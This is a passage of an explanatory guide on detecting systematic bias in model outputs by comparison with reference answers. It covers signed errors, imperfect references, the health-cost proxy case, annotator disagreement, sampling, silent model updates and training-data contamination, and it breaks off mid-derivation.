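# Detecting systematic bias in model outputs by comparison with reference answers

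## What a comparison with reference answers can show

Systematic bias in a model's outputs is error that persists in one direction or follows some feature of the input, so it does not average out over many items. One way to look for it is to compare the outputs with reference answers, which the evaluator takes as correct. The model may be any program that returns an answer, called its output, for each item it receives. It could be a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a text) that scores essays or answers exam questions, or a classifier that sorts comments into toxic and harmless. The items that have reference answers form the reference sample, which is usually a small part of everything the model will process.

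Researchers often call reference answers a gold standard. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026), this means labels from domain experts who follow well-defined guidelines, or labels based on objective information such as a text's known author. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) defines the reference as whatever measurement the researcher would make on every item if time and money were unlimited. For most texts, that means having someone competent read them carefully. Under this definition, a researcher has to decide what to measure before asking whether a model measures it well.

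### Errors with a sign

The signed error of an output is the output minus the reference answer, with its plus or minus sign kept. An invented example shows why the sign matters. Two models score the same four essays on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Essay | Reference score | Model A | Error of A | Model B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 5 | +1 |
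| 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 2 | −1 |

Both models' errors average 1 point in size, but when their signs are included, model A's average +1 and model B's average 0. An evaluator who reported only the size of the errors would rate the two models the same, even though model A raises the class average by a point and model B doesn't change it. Model B is no better for individual pupils, who still get wrong marks. An evaluator can infer from a mean signed error of zero that the errors cancel, but not how large they are.

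Model A's errors look like systematic bias, while Model B's look like random error, which has no consistent direction and averages out over many items. Four essays are far too few to settle either point, because a model whose errors were equally likely to be positive or negative would still produce four positive errors one time in sixteen.

Fang and colleagues report a real case of the pattern in model A. A language model read ten conversations in which students set themselves a study goal, and it rated how specific each goal was, from 0 to 2. Its rating was one point above the expert rating in seven conversations and matched it in the other three. The mean signed error is +0.7, which is large for a scale that spans only two points.

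Random error has little effect on the average of the outputs, but it can distort further calculations that use them. In a simulation by the same team, students' performance rose by 0.50 points for each point of goal specificity. When the specificity scores scattered at random around their true values, the estimated slope was 0.29, compared with 0.49 for error-free scores. When every score was instead one point too high, the slope was still 0.49, so a constant bias can leave a relationship intact even though it shifts the average.

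### Three senses of "bias"

The lean in model A is bias in the statistical sense. People also use the word for a disparity, meaning a difference between groups in the size, direction or type of a model's errors. Suppose that native speakers wrote essays 1 and 3, and people writing in a second language wrote essays 2 and 4. Model B then scores every native speaker one point too high and every second-language writer one point too low. Its mean signed error is still zero, but the gap between the groups is two points, and the errors that looked random follow a feature of the input. Model A has no such gap.

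In everyday speech, "bias" mostly means social prejudice, a hostile or demeaning view of some group. A comparison with reference answers can detect prejudice only indirectly. If the teachers who supplied the reference scores marked down essays in a regional dialect, and a model learned to do the same, its signed errors could be zero in every group and the comparison would miss the prejudice. A disparity can also arise without prejudice, for instance when an image classifier handles dark photographs badly and one hospital's older cameras take darker photographs than another's.

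The introduction to ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), a standard for testing laboratories, says that some professions, including medicine and law, had philosophical objections to the word "bias". ISO responded by inventing a positive counterpart, "trueness".

High accuracy does not rule out a disparity. Ludwig and colleagues prove that even a limit on a model's largest error does not determine the pattern of its errors, which is what distorts a later analysis. In one of their test cases, a language model sorts bills from the United States Congress by policy area. If a model applied the label "health" slightly too readily when the sponsor was a Democrat, it could be right about nearly all bills and still distort a study's findings about which party sponsors health legislation. They also show that when the model's labels are the outcome in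 a linear regression, the error in the estimated coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same explanatory variable. With two groups, this is the difference between their mean signed errors.

### The reference has errors too

Everything so far took the reference answers to be right. Write M for the model's output on an item, R for the reference answer and T for the true value, which nobody observes. Adding and subtracting T gives

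M − R = (M − T) − (R − T).

The left side is what the evaluator can compute. The right side is the model's error minus the reference's error. Averaging over the items gives the same relation for the means:

mean difference = bias of the model − bias of the reference.

The mean difference therefore equals the model's bias only if the reference has none. In the study-goal example, the experts' ratings average 1.0 and the model's average 1.7. If the true average is 1.0, the model is too generous by 0.7. If it is 1.7, the model is unbiased and the experts are too severe by 0.7. If it is 1.4, the model is too generous by 0.3 and the experts are too severe by 0.4. The ten pairs of ratings are consistent with all three cases, and Fang and colleagues note that their example does not test the quality of the expert ratings. In a pilot with four annotators of PhD-level expertise, agreement exceeded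 0.85. This is good evidence against careless rating but much weaker evidence against a shared bias, since annotators who are all equally strict also agree closely.

The identity also implies that when the model and the reference answers are biased by the same amount in the same direction, the mean difference is zero and the comparison doesn't reveal the bias. This is a risk when the reference answers began as a language model's drafts, which is one reason to draft them with a different model from the one being tested and have a person check the result.

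When an evaluator subtracts one group's mean difference from another's, any bias that the reference has equally in both groups cancels out. The evaluator can therefore still detect that a model favours native speakers using a panel that is half a point too strict with everybody. A panel that is too strict only with second-language writers is unreliable for this purpose, because its own disparity enters the result in full. Similarly, subtracting one model's signed error from another's removes the reference R, so the evaluator can reliably tell which model gives higher scores on average. Judging which model is nearer the truth still depends on the reference.

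### Origins in metrology and diagnostic testing

Much of this vocabulary comes from metrology, the science of measurement. ISO splits the accuracy of a measurement method into trueness and precision. Trueness is the closeness of the average of many results to the true value, and precision is the closeness of repeated results to one another. Laboratories usually express trueness as a bias and precision as a standard deviation. Because they don't have the true value, they use an "accepted reference value" instead. It may come from scientific theory, from the certified experiments of a national or international organisation, or from the joint work of a scientific group. If none of these is available, laboratories use the mean of a specified population of measurements. A reference score that averages the scores of several expert graders is closest to this last kind of reference value.

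The JCGM (2012), a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies, defines measurement error in its vocabulary as the measured value minus a reference value, which is the signed error above. The committee adds that this error is known when there is a single agreed reference value and unknown when the comparison is with the true value. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft of the next edition, defines error and trueness in terms of reference values in general, with true values as a special case.

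The terms systematic and random error do not carry over exactly from metrology to model evaluation. JCGM defines them by how error behaves when the same thing is measured repeatedly. By that definition, a model that always returns the same output for the same essay has no random error. If model B is such a model, it will score essay 2 one point too low every time. Evaluators of models mostly average over different items, and by random error they mean error without a pattern across those items. Whether they find a pattern depends partly on which features of the items they have recorded, as the example of the second-language writers showed.

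Categories are also difficult to compare because no one can subtract "sport" from "politics". The 2012 vocabulary excludes such properties from measurement, while the 2026 draft has a separate chapter on them. The tools for yes-or-no answers came from medicine, where a test is either positive or negative. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a test or classifier labels positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative. *On the Origin of Sensitivity and Specificity* (Binney, 2021) traces both ideas to blood tests for syphilis in the early 1900s, though many writers credit them to the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy.

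Sensitivity and specificity measure separately two kinds of error that can cancel out in a total. Suppose a reference sample of 200 comments contains 40 toxic ones. A classifier catches 30 of these and wrongly flags 10 of the 160 harmless comments. It flags 40 comments in total, the correct number, so its mean signed error is zero when "toxic" is coded as 1 and "harmless" as 0. But its sensitivity is only 75 percent, and its specificity is about 94 percent. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, made the same observation about mass health examinations. False positives partly compensate for false negatives when the goal is to estimate how common a disease is, but not when it is to find the people who need treatment.

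He wrote mainly about the problem of finding a reference. To learn which of several X-ray techniques detected tuberculosis best, he needed to know who showed signs of the disease, and he could learn that only from the techniques themselves. He called this "a vicious circle". The usual solution was to declare one technique the standard and count every disagreement with it as an error in the others. His data came from about 1,200 residents of a veterans' institution. Each was X-rayed with four techniques, and five specialists read every set of films. On the films that usually served as the standard, one specialist found 56 positive cases and another found 100.

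One reader's results show how misleading the standard itself could be. Judged by his own reading of the standard films, he missed 27, 30 and 24 percent of the positive cases on the three other kinds of film. But when he read the standard films a second time, he found that his first reading had missed 22 percent of the cases he now called positive, so most of the apparent weakness of the other techniques was his own inconsistency. Yerushalmy then counted a case as positive only if at least three of the five specialists had called it positive on the standard films. By the same majority rule, each of the other techniques missed 10 percent. He still did not conclude that they were 90 percent as good as the standard, because some of the remaining error could have come from the standard.

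According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, an imperfect reference can make a medical test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to be wrong about the same patients. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference had little effect on the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests, except when one test shared its errors with the reference and the other did not. The parallel for language models is a comparison of two models against reference answers written by a model closely related to one of them.

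### Causes, fairness and unfamiliar inputs

A comparison can establish that a model's ratings lean one way without explaining why. JCGM notes that the causes of a systematic error may be unknown, and a laboratory can still correct for the error once it knows the size. In the study-goal example, Fang and colleagues found a clue in the reasons that the model gave for one inflated rating. It had praised the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although it was supposed to rate only specificity. They suspected that their prompt defined specificity too loosely and refined it over several rounds, after which an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect rose from 0.222 to 0.894. The improvement supports their suspicion, though several rounds of changes do not isolate a single misreading. This evidence came from changing the prompt, since the comparison alone could show the same seven plus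 signs out of ten whether the prompt was vague, the model was lenient or the experts were strict.

Measuring a disparity also cannot establish whether it is unjust. A two-point gap between native and second-language writers has different implications in a practice exercise than in a university entrance exam. It also matters whether the score was supposed to reward fluent English. These are questions about the purpose of the score and what people owe one another, and measuring the gap more precisely doesn't answer them.

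The last limit is that the comparison measures bias only on inputs like those in the reference sample. People who see a person pass a chemistry exam expect competence at related chemistry tasks, and Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that they expect the same of language models. That expectation is often wrong. One model could reliably work out (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Others answered multiple-choice questions correctly until someone changed the order of the options. These cases date from about 2024, and newer models may well pass them, but caution is still warranted because how similar two inputs look to a person is a poor guide to whether a model will make the same errors on both. An evaluator who measures a bias on school essays has measured it only for essays like those in the sample. The same model may be more biased on job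 applications, biased in the opposite direction or not biased at all, and the evaluator needs reference answers for job applications to find out.

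## Choosing the reference answers and the items

Before collecting any reference answers, an evaluator has to write down what the answers should measure. A usable description specifies the property, the scale, the judge's point of view, and who would make the measurement with an unlimited budget. For essay scores, "essay quality" is too vague, but a usable description might be "the average score that three experienced examiners would give after two readings, using the exam board's marking guide". Hardly anyone can afford that for every essay, but the evaluator can compare the affordable options with it.

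The rubric in the study-goal example shows how much detail this takes. As Fang and colleagues reproduce it, the goal "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. Adding that the tutorial is on Friday morning and that preparing means reading all the materials raises the score only to 1, because some terms are still vague. Naming the five assigned articles raises it to 2.

The annotators' point of view matters as much as the scale. News of a factory closure may be bad for the workers and good for the share price. Annotators for the Financial Phrasebank, a set of about 5,000 sentences from financial news, were therefore told to judge each sentence only as an investor would.

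Fang and colleagues also advise deciding in advance how closely the model must agree with the reference answers to be fit for its purpose. They warn against expecting near-perfect agreement where human annotators agree only moderately, or where the text contains little information about the property, as with personality traits in social media posts.

### Experts, crowds, records and outcomes

Experts are the natural choice when recognising the property takes training. They are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and a small group with the same training may share a bias.

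Crowd workers are cheaper and more numerous, but they may be inattentive, and even random errors can bias the reference answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, the rest are harmless, and workers mislabel a random tenth of each group. They will label 140 comments toxic, 45 correctly and 95 wrongly. A perfect classifier would flag only 50 and so would seem to miss a lot of toxicity. Random errors can cancel out on a numeric scale, but on a yes-or-no scale where one answer is rare, they push the reference toward that answer.

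Some crowd workers also use a language model to do the task, so the reference answers may share the errors of the model under test. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, cites a 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers did so. That estimate came from text-writing tasks, so the share for labelling may differ.

Existing records cost almost nothing, but they were made for another purpose. A diagnosis in a hospital record depends on the doctor's judgement and the clinic's resources as well as the patient's illness, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. Even instrument readings can be biased. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, differ in accuracy between racial groups, according to the same article.

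Later outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, are imperfect reference answers, even though they don't depend on anyone's opinion. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, and an outcome also reflects what happened to people in the meantime.

No source of reference answers is best for every purpose. The choice depends on whether a source's mistakes are likely to vary with the feature under study, because errors that are equal in all groups cancel out when the groups are compared.

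### How health costs hid a bias in health needs

The best-known failure of this kind involved a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one of interest because it is easier to obtain. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. By industry estimates, software of this type covered roughly 200 million people a year. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to produce a risk score for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for a care program with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider the program.

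The score was supposed to reflect health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict health costs. The researchers obtained scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score, using first costs and then health as the reference.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
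|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The program seemed nearly unbiased when its scores were compared with patients' costs, but comparison with their health showed that it underestimated the needs of Black patients throughout the range of scores. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, and laboratory tests showed more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. The bias arose because less money was spent on Black patients' care, an average of $1,801 less per year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower spending to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to the way the health system and its doctors dealt with Black patients.

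Using costs as the reference would have hidden the program's bias, because costs are biased in the same way. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect reference, because it depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often receive fewer of them. If anything, this probably made the measured gap too small.

A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Doctors' decisions corrected little of this shortfall. Of the patients actually enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of scores.

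The team also trained three new predictors in the same way on different targets. Among the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1 percent were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy check would have given little reason to worry about the choice of target.

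The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national data and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the training target to an index that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

On the day the study appeared, two New York State officials wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth Group about its program Impact Pro (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*). They told the company to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it. A broader federal rule, published in May 2024, covers discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Health systems had until May 2025 to comply (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025, *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination*). A court has since struck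 down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing those on race.

Before a project depends on a proxy, evaluators can test it by measuring the preferred quantity on a small sample and checking whether the gap between the two differs between groups. In this case, they could have compared costs with blood tests for a few hundred patients of each race. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the same problem and reports that 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets.

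### When annotators disagree

When several people label an item, the evaluator has to combine their labels into a reference answer, and the method can change the measured bias. Suppose ten annotators read a joke about a religious minority. The three who belong to that minority call it toxic (1), and the other seven call it harmless (0). One model labels the joke harmless. Another returns a probability of 0.3 that it is toxic.

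| Reference answer | Value | Signed error of "harmless" | Signed error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Average of all ten | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| The three minority annotators | 1 | −1 | −0.7 |

Neither model changed between the rows. If the reference sample contains many such jokes, comparison with majority votes will show no bias in the first model, but comparison with averages will show that it flags too little.

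Majority voting works well when most annotators are likely to be right. If each of five independent annotators has an 80 percent chance of recognising an open insult, the majority will recognise it 94 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance of recognising a veiled insult, the majority will recognise it 32 percent of the time, less often than a single annotator would. A model that catches veiled insults will then seem to flag too much when its outputs are compared with the majority's answers.

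Averaging keeps more information, but as Hansen points out, it removes errors only if they are symmetric around zero and there are many annotators. In adjudication, another person, usually a senior one, settles the disputed items. This works well for slips, such as overlooking the word "not", but poorly for differences in values, because it replaces the panel's views with those of one person, whose own bias may affect every disputed item.

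The safest practice is to store every label with an identifier for its annotator, whatever summary the evaluator reports. The evaluator can then recompute the bias under another rule for summarizing the labels. If the bias changes sign, the finding is partly due to the choice of rule. The evaluator can also check whether the model's errors are larger on disputed items than on clear ones.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models agree with different groups of annotators. It used four sets of English texts that people had labelled for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. Three language models labelled each text with three prompts, producing 75,223 labels. The researchers compared these with each individual annotator's labels and estimated how the chance of agreement depended on the annotator's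 gender, race and education, as well as on the model, the prompt and how much the human annotators disagreed.

Brown and colleagues report that disagreement, model and prompt predicted agreement far better than demographics did. Disagreement had by far the largest effect, followed by the model, whose effect varied between datasets, and then the prompt. The estimated probabilities of agreement for the demographic groups all lay between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed with the dataset. For example, the models agreed more often with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but less often in one of the toxicity datasets. They conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers label data this way.

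That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Part of the main result follows from arithmetic, as the study acknowledges, because when five annotators split three to two, no single label can agree with more than three of them. The study also merged all non-white annotators into one category, which could hide a disagreement with one group among them. Agreement rates also don't show whether a model flags too much or too little. Suppose one group calls 30 of 100 comments toxic, and another group calls the same 30 toxic plus 20 others. A model that flags the 30 and 10 of the other 20 agrees with each group on 90 comments, but it flags 10 too many by the first group's standard and 10 too few by the second's.

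The same paper cites several earlier studies in which annotators' characteristics influenced their labels, and two which found that majority labels can systematically under-represent minority annotators. These findings are compatible with the new results, because groups of annotators can differ from one another while a model agrees about equally often with each. The earlier findings are reason enough for an evaluator to record who the annotators were and to recruit people from the groups that the texts concern. The new results are some reassurance that the three models tested, all from 2024, didn't consistently agree more with one group than with others.

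### Drawing the items

The simplest way to get a reference sample that represents the intended population is to draw it at random from that population. If the model will score next year's exam essays from all schools, essays from the three schools that replied first are a poor substitute for a random sample. Essays that already have scores from two examiners are also a poor substitute, because schools often ask for a second opinion on difficult essays.

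A random sample may contain very few members of a rare group. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the sample across labels and stratifying it, which means drawing separately from each subgroup in the analysis. This gives better information about rare cases, but the evaluator has to weight the results to match the population before reporting an overall figure.

Take a population in which 90 percent of essays come from native speakers and 10 percent from second-language writers. The evaluator draws 100 essays from each group and finds mean signed errors of +0.2 and −0.6. The plain average over the 200 essays is −0.2, which suggests a harsh model. The correct overall figure is

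0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = +0.12,

so the model is slightly generous on the whole. The two group figures are right either way, and so is the gap of 0.8 between them. Only the overall average needs the weights. Sensitivity and specificity likewise survive a sample that contains equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, since each describes only one of the two kinds.

To reweight the sample, the evaluator must record how likely each item was to be selected. Brown and colleagues chose 2,095 of 159,463 Wikipedia comments so that all levels of annotator disagreement were equally represented. That suits a study of disagreement, but the raw agreement rate in their sample is a poor estimate of the rate among Wikipedia comments in general. As a simple check, the evaluator can compare the weighted sample with the population on features available for both, such as text length, date and the distribution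 of the model's outputs. These should roughly match. How many items each group needs depends on chance variation, which a later section covers.

### Blinding and verification bias

Annotators should not see the model's output before they give their own label. An examiner who hesitates between a 3 and a 4 is likely to settle on 4 if the screen already shows the model's 4. The reference then moves towards the output, and the signed errors shrink even though the model is no better. The same risk arises when a person checks reference answers drafted by a language model. Hiding the writer's name and school also helps, because they might influence the examiner directly. If annotators have already labelled the sample with the outputs in view, the evaluator can have others relabel a random part of it without seeing the outputs. Noticeably larger errors against the new labels suggest that the first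 annotators followed the model.

A more serious distortion arises when annotators label only the outputs that look suspicious. In medicine this is called verification bias. Doctors confirm the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive, so they rarely discover the cases that the test missed. The classifier from the previous section flagged 40 of 200 comments, 30 of them correctly, and missed 10 toxic comments among the other 160. A moderation team that checked only the 40 flagged comments would find none of those 10.

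| | All 200 comments | Only the 40 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong labels | 10% | 25% |
| Mean signed error | 0 | +0.25 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 100% |
| Specificity | 94% | 0% |

The team would wrongly conclude both that the classifier flags far too much and that it never misses anything. Labelling more flagged comments wouldn't help, because the 10 missed ones are all among the unflagged comments. Labelling a random sample of the unflagged comments would help. If the team labels 80 of the 160, it can expect to find about 5 toxic ones. Since it sampled half of them, it doubles that number to estimate 10 missed comments, which gives a sensitivity of 75 percent.

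Drawing the reference sample from user complaints distorts a comparison in much the same way. If native speakers appeal against low essay marks more often than second-language writers do, a sample of appeals will overrepresent the errors that hurt native speakers and include none of the errors that made a mark too high. Implausible results, such as a sensitivity of exactly 100 percent or a sample with no missed cases, should prompt the evaluator to check how the items were chosen.

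### Checking labels by reconstructing the text

All of this work costs money, and human labels have their own faults. Hansen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, proposes a way to validate a model's labels without a human reference, based on the idea that a good label should help to reconstruct the text it describes. The paper appeared as a preliminary staff paper in a Federal Reserve Board series and doesn't represent the Board's position.

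The method starts with a language model that assigns a label to a text, such as "negative". The model then writes many new texts, N in all, to fit that label and a broad description of the original's topic, style and length. A separate program converts each text to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test statistic is the average similarity between the original y and the new texts yᵢ:

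τ = (1/N) Σ cos(y, yᵢ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. To find out how large τ should be for a correct label, the researcher lets generated texts take the place of the original and computes the same average many times. The test rejects the label if the real τ falls below the lowest 5 percent of these values.

A result counts only if the model passes two preliminary checks. First, when the model labels texts it has generated, it must return the label it generated each text from, at least 90 percent of the time in Hansen's tests. Second, the texts it generates for different labels must be clearly different from each other.

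These checks are good at exposing badly defined labels. In trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on five financial texts, every label passed when the options were positive, neutral and negative. On a five-step scale, the model labelled two of the texts "mostly negative", but when it wrote passages to fit that label, it gave only 7 percent and 5 percent of them the same label. In another trial, the model judged whether a passage from a bank's annual report was clear or vague. It recovered the intended label 65 percent of the time without a definition of clarity and 100 percent of the time with one.

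The results are weaker where human labels are available for comparison. Hansen applied the test to 200 sentences from the Financial Phrasebank, of which 166 passed the preliminary checks. Her published figures give these counts:

| | Test accepts the model's label | Test rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the human label | 104 | 26 |
| Model differs from the human label | 21 | 15 |

So the test accepted more than half of the labels that contradicted the human ones. Hansen suggests that the model's labels sometimes reflected a meaning the annotators missed, and some examples support this. One sentence was about restructuring costs of 30 million euros. All the annotators labeled it neutral, but the model labeled it negative, as many investors probably would.

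The rest may instead reflect a bias in the model toward "positive". In all 36 disagreements the human label was "neutral", and the model chose "positive" in 31 of them. A model that labels ordinary company news "positive" will also write ordinary company news when asked for positive news. Its labels and reconstructions will then match, and the test will accept them. Hansen acknowledges that the test cannot detect labelling and writing errors that exactly offset each other, but considers such errors highly unlikely. That seems right for a complete swap of positive and negative. A slight bias seems more plausible, because the same model does both tasks and may well apply the same standard for "positive" in each.

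The method therefore can't replace reference answers in a search for systematic bias. It gives no signed error, and it is worst at detecting a consistent misunderstanding, the kind of error that matters most in such a search. It may not work at all for hate speech, since many models will refuse to write the examples. It is more useful earlier, when an evaluator can run the two preliminary checks on draft labels and redefine any that fail before paying anyone to annotate the sample.

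## Fixing the model version and checking its training data

Ludwig and colleagues treat a language model as two algorithms. The first learns from a training dataset t. This training produces the second, the text generator, which turns any text σ that a user enters into a response, written m̂(σ; t). Their analysis conditions on t, so it takes the training data as given and assumes nothing about how the model would behave after different training. The model is then a fixed mapping from text to text, and its bias, measured as the mean signed error on a set of essays, is a property of that one trained model.

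If the developer retrains the model, the training dataset t changes and the result is a new mapping. This dataset includes the data from later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, so an update meant only to make a model more polite also changes t. The updated model may have much the same bias as the old one, but the evaluator has to compare its outputs with reference answers again to find out. The text generator also includes the prompt and sampling settings, so the evaluator has to keep the whole configuration fixed.

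### Model names and model versions

Most evaluators reach large models through a company's API, a programming interface that accepts requests and returns outputs, and identify the model only by name. A snapshot name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to one fixed version, while an alias such as gpt-5 can point to a different version next month. In an extreme case described in *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. Anyone who measured a bias at the start of that period and corrected for it at the end would have applied the correction to a different model.

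A model's name doesn't reliably show whether its version is fixed, so the evaluator has to check the documentation. Since its Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used names without dates for fixed snapshots. OpenAI updates the models behind names containing "latest" without notice, according to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*.

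Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models. All nine used some kind of versioned model name, but only five documented a snapshot that users could pin, and only two published a list of which alias pointed to which snapshot. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in the company's published evaluations. One rater did the scoring, though a co-author then audited the evidence.

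A provider can change a model's outputs by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, or by editing hidden instructions, adjusting a safety filter or routing requests differently. Two hosts can therefore respond differently to the same input under one model name. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have. Hosts may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Of the seven hosts in the survey, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model.

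### How often hosted models change

Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) gave language models the same labelling tasks repeatedly over several months. Ludwig and colleagues cite their finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave different results from month to month for the same prompt, although OpenAI had announced no change. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the variation was large enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance. The models' results also varied more than those of human coders, except for a Llama model that the researchers ran on their own computers, which varied less.

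Timoneda and Vallejo Vera take the exception as a sign that the problem lies with proprietary models more than with language models in general. They also point out that the comparison with people set several different models against a single pool of crowd workers, and nobody knows whether several pools would have been as steady. This second point weakens the claim that people are steadier than models, but it doesn't explain the monthly changes in GPT-4o.

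Some of that variation could be random, because most models pick each word partly by chance. An evaluator can measure the random variation by repeating the task several times on one day. In one such test by Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the open-weight model Gemma 4 (its developer publishes the weights) scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a measure of labelling quality that runs from 0 to 1. A change of 0.05 a month later would be hard to attribute to chance, because the repeat runs differed by so little.

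Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes on a much larger scale. Before a model produces a token, which is a word or part of a word, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model, because a server processes many users' requests together and the mix affects the arithmetic. The test therefore compares averages:

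S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in two adjacent 24-hour windows, and n is the number of different tokens. The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean.

Even with this strict threshold, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider). They asked some of the providers about earlier cases. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they found one on a copy of GPT-4o that Azure hosted.

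Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Choosing an open-weight model therefore offers little protection if somebody else runs it. Evaluators can download the weights and run the model themselves, or use a host that identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents. Abraham and Bucknall found one host that did this, Replicate.

The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in the reply to "x" need not affect essay scores. An alarm is a reason to repeat the comparison with reference answers. The method also needs log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned them. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a test that needs only the output text. It finds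 inputs for which even a tiny change in the model greatly alters the outputs, then monitors those inputs.

A pinned snapshot's performance may still vary over time. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Scores averaged 0.63 out of 1 and showed no long-term drift. But regular cycles accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in the ten-run averages, with a swing of 0.14 between the highest and lowest points.

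Chauvin and colleagues were monitoring the same snapshot in those months and detected no change. The two results are compatible, because windows of 24 hours average out any daily cycle and small shifts fall below the threshold. The evidence for a daily cycle is indirect, since the analysis found no peak at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff infer the cycle from peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours, but a daily rhythm that varies over the week should produce peaks at about 21 and 28 hours. They suspect that providers take shortcuts when servers are busy, which nobody outside the company can check. Their study also covers only one model and one problem.

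Sending the items in random order is an easy precaution. If an evaluator sends native speakers' essays on Monday and second-language writers' essays on Saturday, any change in the model between those days will look like a disparity between the groups. Running the same few dozen reference items at the start and end of a project also helps. If their mean signed error changes by more than it does between repeat runs on one day, the model has probably changed in a way that matters for the finding. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend reporting the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, software and date of access. They would count a replication as successful if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original mean.

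Even a stable snapshot is available only as long as someone hosts it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, and Amazon's cloud service listed it only until September. After that, outside researchers could not repeat a bias measurement on it.

### When the model has seen the test

A fixed model can still give a misleading result if its training data included the test items. Ludwig and colleagues derive how large the distortion is. Let ℓᵣ be the loss on item r, a number that measures how wrong the output is, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let tᵣ record whether item r was in the training data. Then

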